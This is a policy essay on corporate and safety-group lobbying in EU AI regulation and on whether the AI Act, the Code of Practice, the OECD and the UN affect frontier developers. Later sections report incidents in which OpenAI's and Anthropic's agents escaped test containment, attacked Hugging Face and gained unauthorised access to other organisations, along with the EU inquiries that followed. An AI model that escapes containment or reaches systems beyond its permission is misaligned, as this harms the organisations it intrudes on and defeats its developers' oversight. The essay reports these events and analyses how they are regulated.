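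The meeting figures are harder to dismiss. NGOs make up 27% of the register but took part in only 16% of the Commission's meetings. In 2025, 69% of meetings with commissioners' cabinets were with companies or business associations, according to Table.Media figures quoted by LobbyControl. The NGO share had fallen from 22% under the previous Commission. The imbalance was greatest for the 13 commissioners behind the Commission's simplification packages, who held 84% of their 2025 meetings with business and 7.8% with civil society (The Good Lobby, *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?*, 2026). Those packages also cover subjects such as farming and chemicals, so the figure is weak evidence about AI in particular.

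### The safety organisations and their money

Several non-profit organisations lobby for stricter rules on frontier AI. CeSIA works in Paris, The Future Society in Brussels, and Pour Demain in Switzerland and Brussels. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works mainly with diplomats at the UN. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation with staff in Brussels, is best known for its March 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months.

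The EU register does not allow a fair comparison between their lobbying budgets and Meta's. Since September 2021, registrants that call themselves non-commercial have had to declare their whole budget and main funders but not what they spend on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, both registered lobbyists, want everyone to publish the same figures.

One well-documented activity is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which CeSIA and The Future Society organised with a research centre at Berkeley. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, announced it at the General Assembly. The organisers had excellent access and may have helped put red lines on the agenda of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, but governments have not reached the agreement they asked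 for.

The Future Society also supplied material to campaigners who care more about corporate power than about loss of control. *Byte by byte* quotes the society's report on foundation models, which accused developers of "corporate irresponsibility" for warning regulators about the dangers of their technology while racing to build it.

Much of the money behind AI safety work comes from a few rich donors. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. This is more than three times the digital industry's declared annual spending on lobbying in Brussels, though the institute works worldwide and can spread the gift over many years. Other large donors include Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook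 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic.

### The argument that companies capture regulators

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, lawmakers who know that they do not understand a technology ask for help from those who do, and the dominant companies that provide it are not disinterested. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

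1. Companies hold the knowledge that regulation needs.
2. Officials depend on companies for this knowledge.
3. The companies' advice follows their interests.
4. Decisions follow the advice.

If all four hold, decisions follow the companies' interests. This is capture only if the decisions also harm the public and continue to do so.

Developers hold most of the knowledge about unreleased models. The UN's Scientific Panel complained that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. But regulators also need to know whether a rule will stand up in court and what happens to people whom an AI system misjudges, and companies have no special knowledge of either. In the US consultations that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length.

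Officials partly choose how much they depend on companies. The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, and more than 1,000 people took part in workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting (Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*). Even if they did, the experts could also consult many other people.

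The Commission held five "reality check" workshops to prepare its digital simplification package of November 2025, which included the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. LobbyControl reports that 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The Commission also skipped the usual impact assessment because it considered the changes purely technical, according to *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a paper by von Eynern and Schnock for a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats. An impact assessment would have required officials to do some analysis of their own.

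### Whether the advice follows the companies' interests

In 2023 it usually did. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government that show what companies wanted from the last stage of negotiations on the AI Act. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company does not put on the market. (Three years later, developers' internal use of unreleased models was among the main worries of the Commission's Expert Forum.)

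Meta sent governments a 134-page table that imitated the negotiators' working document. The first three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. A column headed "Meta's suggestion" replaced the one for the negotiators' draft compromise. Officials could have copied from it directly, and few charities could afford to produce anything similar.

Companies have also asked for rules. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both asked the Security Council for incident reporting and common ways of testing models. Such requests are weak evidence against the third premise, because rules can suit the companies that ask for them. A licensing system, for example, would be a smaller burden for OpenAI than for a new competitor. Companies may also say something different in private. In 2023, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* accused them of publicly calling for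 AI regulation while fighting the rules on foundation models.

A company's position is more telling when it accepts a specific duty that would burden it. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies meets this test better than a general call for global standards does.

AI companies also disagree with one another. Hugging Face, which profits from openly shared models, warned the Security Council against letting fear drive decisions, while Anthropic called for a slower pace. Groups outside the AI industry have interests to protect too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A regulator that listened only to these groups might hold back useful products.

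### Whether decisions follow the advice

Companies won some points on the AI Act and lost others. Microsoft wanted independent experts removed from the text, and the final Act lets developers do their own testing. But the US government had also sent European policymakers suggested edits in August 2023, including one that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules too. The lobbying papers show who asked for the change, but not whose request led to it.

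Google and Microsoft both wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". They lost, and the final Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data and to have a copyright policy. Microsoft and OpenAI also failed to persuade the EU to regulate only the uses of AI. Corporate Europe Observatory complains in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the last trilogue "severely watered down" most duties on general-purpose AI. The group is right that Parliament had asked for more, but the final duties still went much further than the companies wanted.

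The strongest evidence for the charge of capture is the delay to the rules on high-risk uses. According to LobbyControl, the Commission's simplification package closely matched the demands of large technology companies. Parliament and the Council then restored a registration duty for high-risk systems but kept the delay. Von Eynern and Schnock worry that the delay will expose women and marginalised groups to biased hiring software for longer.

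LobbyControl also writes that corporate lobbyists are "pushing at an open door", which undercuts its own argument. If the door was open, the companies may not have needed to push. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticised the AI Act in September 2024, several heads of government wanted a delay, and the technical standards were late. Meta's open letter against European over-regulation, "EU needs AI", came out less than two weeks after the Draghi report. (At least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, took its money or were close partners, according to LobbyControl.)

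Von Eynern and Schnock have a better reply to this objection. They argue that technology companies spent years presenting regulation as the opposite of innovation, until politicians believed it. If so, the companies helped make politicians receptive to their lobbying, which would be a form of agenda-setting. This is plausible, but weak growth and American competition would have pushed politicians the same way.

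The four premises leave out threats and similar pressure, to which better-informed officials would be just as exposed. In 2023 Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back. In February 2025 Meta's senior lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would ask Donald Trump for help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. LobbyControl also reports that in March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion competition fine for Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

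The charge of capture is not proven for frontier AI. The duties on the most capable models survived both the 2023 dispute and the 2026 simplification, and the Commission can now fine companies that break them. The charge is more convincing for high-risk uses, where companies got a delay that probably leaves some people worse off. But the delay is temporary. If the EU postponed the rules again when the standards were ready and there was no new reason for delay, the charge would be much stronger.

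### People who change jobs

Companies also gain influence by hiring people from government. LobbyControl lists this "revolving door" among corporate lobbyists' usual techniques, along with exclusive events and commissioned studies. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral, is the best-known French example of the revolving door in AI. In Brussels, Aura Salla moved from the Commission to Meta's lobbying office in 2020, then won a Finnish seat in the European Parliament in 2024.

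A former official knows which adviser reads the file and when a ministry's position becomes hard to change, and can still get former colleagues on the phone. The prospect of a job may matter more than this knowledge and access, because an official who hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason to be agreeable now. That reason exists even if nobody ever makes an offer, and no register would record it.

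Governments also need people who have trained or tested large models, and most of them have worked for developers. A total ban on moves between developers and government would leave the AI Office with fewer staff who could tell when a company was misleading it. EU rules therefore mostly impose waiting periods. Former commissioners must wait two years before lobbying their old institution on matters from their portfolio, and a former president must wait three.

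### The same premises applied to donors

*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, makes the most careful argument about funded expertise. SOMO accepts that think tanks funded by technology companies may believe everything they write. It objects that the companies fund these think tanks because their analysis mostly supports the companies' positions.

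Company funding can affect policy even when the experts it supports say what they believe. Suppose two of ten economists oppose a rule, and a company pays for those two to write reports and travel to Brussels. Officials will hear more from them than from the other eight, and may conclude that economists are against the rule.

Donors who worry about catastrophic risk also choose whom to fund, so each of the four premises has a counterpart. A small group of researchers holds much of the knowledge about loss of control, and ministers and diplomats depend on a few of them, particularly Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Donors naturally support people who share their concerns, and officials then hear a lot about catastrophe and perhaps less about other harms. *Brainrot*, whose subtitle describes deskilling and addiction as overlooked AI risks, criticises priorities that come from corporate initiatives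 and technical research.

A related charge is that companies benefit from the safety agenda. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which Tran and colleagues cite, is about how "AI safety" is used against regulatory oversight. A company could, for example, fund research on distant risks to distract officials from rules that would bind it now. The charge does not fit well with Bengio's request for licensing, which would burden developers immediately, but it is a reasonable suspicion about voluntary safety pledges.

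Defenders of the safety organisations reply that groups such as CeSIA have no products to sell, so they would gain no sales if the EU required independent tests. Scientists who do not depend on these donors, including those on the UN's 40-member Panel, also support the organisations' main claims. Defenders add that in a city where industry had 84 of 97 high-level meetings on AI, the danger is that officials hear too little from people outside the companies.

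The reply about money is good but incomplete. An organisation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk will find it hard to say that the risk is small, since it would lose its purpose and probably its funding. Some donors also had a financial interest as early investors in Anthropic, which could gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. An organisation that takes money from these donors should say so when it briefs an official about developers.

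The charge against safety organisations is weakest on the fourth premise. A few famous speakers and a sympathetic hearing are not enough to show capture, and governments have adopted few of the organisations' main demands. The 2023 pause letter did not lead to a pause, and EU leaders' plans in Dublin were mostly about building European AI rather than restraining it. Some of the organisations' ideas may have entered the AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk, but Parliament, several governments and many academics also wanted rules on these models.

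In the United States, both sides of the debate over AI safeguards now fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a campaign network founded by investors and technology executives including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million with its affiliates in the last five months of 2025, von Eynern and Schnock report. Public First was founded in response, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its co-founder Brad Carson said that his side had $50 million and the support of 80% of the public. Europe restricts campaign finance much more tightly, so money there goes mainly into lobbying and research.

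### Who is missing

Neither set of organisations represents most of the people AI will affect. The EU register covers organisations in 140 countries, but the United States and Britain each have more registrants than most EU member states. A small African country will receive the same frontier models as France but has no vote on the AI Act. It could lobby in Brussels, but a government with few digital officials is unlikely to.

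Trade unions have a direct interest in software that selects job applicants or monitors staff, but they had only two of the 55 places in the group that prepared the OECD's AI principles. In February 2026, unions and NGOs told von der Leyen that companies had privileged access to the Commission's deregulation agenda (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU trade unions and NGOs release joint declaration*, 2026). The declaration covered environmental and social rules in general, so AI was at most a small part of the complaint.

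People harmed by an AI system often organise only afterwards. *Byte by byte* reports that biased algorithms falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud in countries including the Netherlands and Australia. Those people can now campaign, but the future victims of a cyberattack by a frontier model cannot, because nobody knows who they are. Safety organisations say they work on behalf of such people, though nobody chose them to do so.

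### What governments have tried

Disclosure has gone furthest. The Commission's extended rules on meetings now cover more than 1,400 officials, and 4,112 organisations joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds in most earlier years. But the NGO share of meetings stayed at 16%, according to Kergueno, so the public learned more about access while who got it did not change. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings, but they may still meet unregistered lobbyists. Only slightly more than half of the members log organisations under their registered names, which makes the records hard to analyse.

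LobbyControl wants a legally binding lobby register with fines, and a "firewall" against technology companies like the one that limits tobacco companies' contact with EU officials. A binding register would be sensible, given the errors in the current one. A firewall would suit frontier AI less well, because health officials can regulate cigarettes without manufacturers' help in understanding them, while the AI Office needs developers to explain their models.

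Another remedy is to pay for participation. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms in European standard-setting. Companies will be able to use such standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. But a funded consumer group still has fewer engineers than Google, and complaints have continued. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies but cannot impose penalties, opened an inquiry into whether the Commission ensures that AI standard-setting is transparent and inclusive. The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026, and the Ombudsman wrote to its president again in May (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

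Testing by public bodies addresses the first two premises most directly. Britain and France have national institutes that evaluate AI, and the AI Office can evaluate models itself. An official whose own institute has tested a model can check a developer's claim about it instead of deciding whom to trust. The institutes still need access to models before release, and they recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, who can usually pay more.

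## Whether these bodies change what frontier developers do

Lobbyists and safety organisations work in Brussels, Paris and New York because they expect decisions there to affect the companies that build frontier models. A sceptic would reply that such decisions mostly don't, and would argue from three premises:

1. Frontier developers answer to the US government, the Chinese government and their investors.
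2. European ministers, the OECD and the United Nations control none of these.
3. A public body can change what a company does only if it controls somebody the company answers to.

If all three hold, influence in these settings has little effect on how developers train, test and release their models. The first two are mostly true. The third is wrong about the EU, which can set conditions on what companies sell there. By December 2026, however, the Commission had barely begun to use that power.

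### Washington, Beijing and the investors

When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026, no European minister or UN body could have stopped it. Chinese developers similarly depend on their own government, which has required companies to register most public chatbots since 2023. Investors decide whether a developer can pay for its next training run.

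But investors want revenue, and some of it comes from Europe. So they care about any rule that could keep a model off the EU market, even though no EU official has authority over them. The first premise leaves out customers, and it is mainly through customers that EU law affects an American company.

The second premise is easier to defend. The United States can block texts in both the OECD and the Security Council. It can also put pressure on the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen postponed a competition fine for Google in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The sceptic could therefore argue more convincingly that Washington does not need to control the AI Act if it can make the Commission afraid to enforce it.

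### The AI Act's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one with no office in Europe. The extra duties on models with systemic risk, such as testing and incident reporting, apply even if the developer releases the model under an open licence, and the security duty also covers the model's physical infrastructure, according to Arab 48.

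The Act does not say how much testing is enough, or who inside a company should be able to stop a release. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of this. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

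OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. For example, the executive who launches a model might own its risks, while a separate team checks her work and somebody else tells the board whether those checks are reliable. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation and a checklist. It came out more than a year after the Code, so companies had probably been guessing what some of these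 requirements meant.

Several signatories had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it may have changed their practices less than its length suggests. But it does make the frameworks harder to abandon, because a signatory that dropped its framework now would have to explain to a regulator how it still complied with the law. In 2024, when the frameworks were voluntary, it would have had to explain itself only to journalists.

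### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them, they escalate roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office asks a developer for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not good enough, it evaluates the model itself.
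3. It requires the developer to correct what is wrong.
4. In serious cases, it restricts the model's availability in the EU.

The evaluation can take place before a model's release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

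The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is more likely to be right because he is a lawyer who represents developers and writes about the text of the requests. He notes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

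Press reports say that more than 30 companies received requests, but most of the requests had little to do with frontier risk. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety, while about 20 got questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, which is hard to reconcile with her figures. The recipients included Chinese companies, so the AI Office has at least questioned developers from both countries in the sceptic's first premise.

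The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful for frontier AI, because a developer's employees can see what it does with a model before release, while outsiders cannot.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act has a scientific panel separate from the UN's. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk that the office has missed. An alert does not bind the office, but ignoring one would be awkward if the risk then materialised. Yoshua Bengio, who advises on frontier risk at the UN, also belongs to this panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

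The panel has already contributed to enforcement. Virkkunen called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which AI agents had escaped control. Afterwards, members supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

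This is better evidence of influence than most expert groups can offer, because the experts' questions went into a formal request that the companies had reason to take seriously. But the Commission is describing its own panel and does not say which questions came from the members, and the AI Office would surely have asked about containment even without the panel.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

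The inquiries concern the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the unauthorised access Anthropic's models gained to three other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

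In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or ordered either to change anything.

It may turn out that the Act does not cover these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal question. There are at least three answers to it:

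- Some lawyers say the exemption puts the tests out of reach.
- A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face.
- Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The plain wording of the exemption supports the lawyers. Article 55 supports the third reading, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The official's compromise may be hard to defend in court, since it makes the law's application depend on where an escaped agent goes. The official also treated the effect on the EU market as settled, although the Commission was still asking the companies whether any organisation in the EU had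 been affected.

Virkkunen has taken a broader view than her official, defending the Act as covering a model's whole life cycle. On 1 December she said that developers may not continue developing a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. If the Commission cannot apply its rules during testing, it is hard to see how it would enforce that ban before something goes wrong.

The answer matters a great deal for loss of control. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate what developers sell to Europeans but not what they do with unreleased models, which worried the Commission's Expert Forum. Even if the official is right, the EU can act only after a model has escaped.

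If the replies of 24 November show that both companies now isolate their test environments much more strictly, that would be only weak evidence that EU law works, because any company whose agents had just attacked strangers would want to prevent a repeat. Stronger evidence would be a safeguard that a developer adopted after the AI Office criticised its absence, or a model that it released later or in a different form because of an evaluation in Brussels.

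The threat of American retaliation could also stop the Commission from going further. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the first two developers to face proceedings would both be American. The Commission also has reason to hesitate because restricting a leading model would cut European companies off from it while EU leaders are trying to get businesses to use AI faster. Still, Virkkunen has said publicly that the industry's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity might be part of its marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

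### What the OECD and the UN can show

The sceptic's argument is much stronger against the OECD and the UN, which cannot keep a model off any market. The OECD's best claim to have changed companies' conduct is the Hiroshima reporting framework. Companies changed their conduct by publishing answers to its questions, which they probably would not have done in this form without the OECD. But they may have adopted the practices they describe for reasons other than the questionnaire.

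So far, companies have asked more of governments at the UN than governments have asked of them. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei brought their own proposals to the Security Council in September, while governments have not yet negotiated any text in the Global Dialogue. The UN's work would influence developers only if it led a company to change a test, delay a release or disclose something it had wanted to keep private. Because a company could do any of these in response to its customers or the EU instead, attributing the change to the UN would also require some record of the company's reasons.

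An indirect effect is more likely. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents refers to the OECD's definitions. If the AI Office used similar definitions for frontier models, the OECD's non-binding text would help determine what developers must report to the EU.

### Forums that compete for the subject

Governments and companies can also take frontier AI to several other places:

| Forum | Who takes part | What it has produced |
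|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Governments and companies, with a guest list that depends on the host | Declarations, and the companies' promises in Seoul |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | The Hiroshima code of conduct for developers |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | A channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026 |
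| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China and the countries that join it | China proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its planned seat |
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | Promises on internal controls and outside auditors, September 2026 |

None of these bodies can fine a developer, but the Seoul summit is some evidence that a voluntary promise can change what companies do. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so they had little more to do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published one within about a week of the Paris meeting. They might have done so eventually without the promise, but the deadline is the most plausible reason they all did it at the same time. The Code of Practice then made such a framework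 part of complying with EU law.

The summits have since moved away from safety, and their names reflect this, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris. The summits had extracted promises from developers in Seoul, but they were becoming more general meetings about AI. The hosts had good reasons for this, since most of their guests cared more about investment and access.

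The US-China dialogue fits the sceptic's first premise best, because those two governments can give orders to nearly every frontier developer. But an incident channel only lets each government learn what has gone wrong in the other's country, and doesn't require companies to test anything. The Shanghai organisation is less likely to affect American developers, who have no reason to answer to it. It could matter more to the UN, where developing countries would have less need to bargain for training and computing power if they got them through Shanghai.

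The White House accord involves the companies most directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Donald Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable. A signatory under investigation in Brussels could cite its auditor as proof that it already has enough oversight, a kind of forum shopping. But this could backfire, since the AI Office could ask to see what the auditor wrote.

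### Independent evaluators inside the laboratories

Most of these forums have discussed the idea that outsiders should check frontier models. In 2023 the Spanish presidency's plan for the AI Act included external audits of the most capable models, but the final text did not. The Code of Practice partly restored the idea in 2025. Signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for such evaluators and found none.

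Because of that exception, it matters who counts as qualified. On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. In late August, the AI Office sent guidance on external evaluation along with its requests for information. The officials had therefore been working on outside evaluation for some time when the heads of AI companies began to promote a more ambitious version.

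External evaluators may get only limited access to a model for a few weeks before its release. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the company instead. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month. In October, Hungary took the idea further by proposing EU experts with the power to stop a model's development. Its minister Zoltán Tanács later noted the similarity to Amodei's proposals, according to 444.

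On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluation", to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It cites a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a white paper from the research centre GovAI, and principles by Apollo Research, which tests models. The AI Office wants to know, among other things:

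- whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally
- who should grade the evaluators, and whether a regulator could do it
- on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and for how long
- whether evaluators should have to rotate, or wait before changing jobs.

The citations are good evidence that the evaluation groups helped set the agenda, since the AI Office offers their texts as examples of what a proposal could cover. Some of these groups would also get work from a rule requiring embedded evaluators. The call does not mention Amodei. His essay may have encouraged the AI Office to move from external to embedded evaluators, but the groups' papers could have prompted that change without it.

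By early December, at least six versions of the idea existed:

| Version | What it provides for | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A duty to test models and reduce systemic risks, without a requirement to use outsiders | Yes |
| Code of Practice | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Only indirectly: signing is voluntary, but the Commission can judge signatories by it |
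| Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises | Evaluators inside the company | No |
| White House accord | An external auditor | No |
| Hungary's non-paper | EU experts who could slow or stop development | No |
| AI Office's call | Employee-like access over an extended period | No |

The most binding text has the weakest requirements, and the most demanding proposal is only a discussion paper. Companies can withdraw their own promises at any time and choose which evaluators to give access.

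Outside evaluators also bring risks. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration error at its testing partner, Irregular. Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of agents included independent evaluators as well as developers. Giving more outsiders access to unreleased models creates more places from which a model could escape or be stolen, so the AI Office would have to set security requirements for evaluators too.

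Embedded evaluation could become binding without a new law. Article 55 requires developers to test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, and the AI Office says its January workshop is about the state of the art in embedded evaluations. If enough companies let evaluators in voluntarily and the AI Office began to treat this as normal practice, a developer that refused might have to explain why its own testing was as good. The developer could challenge that reading of Article 55 in court, probably starting with the exemption for research.
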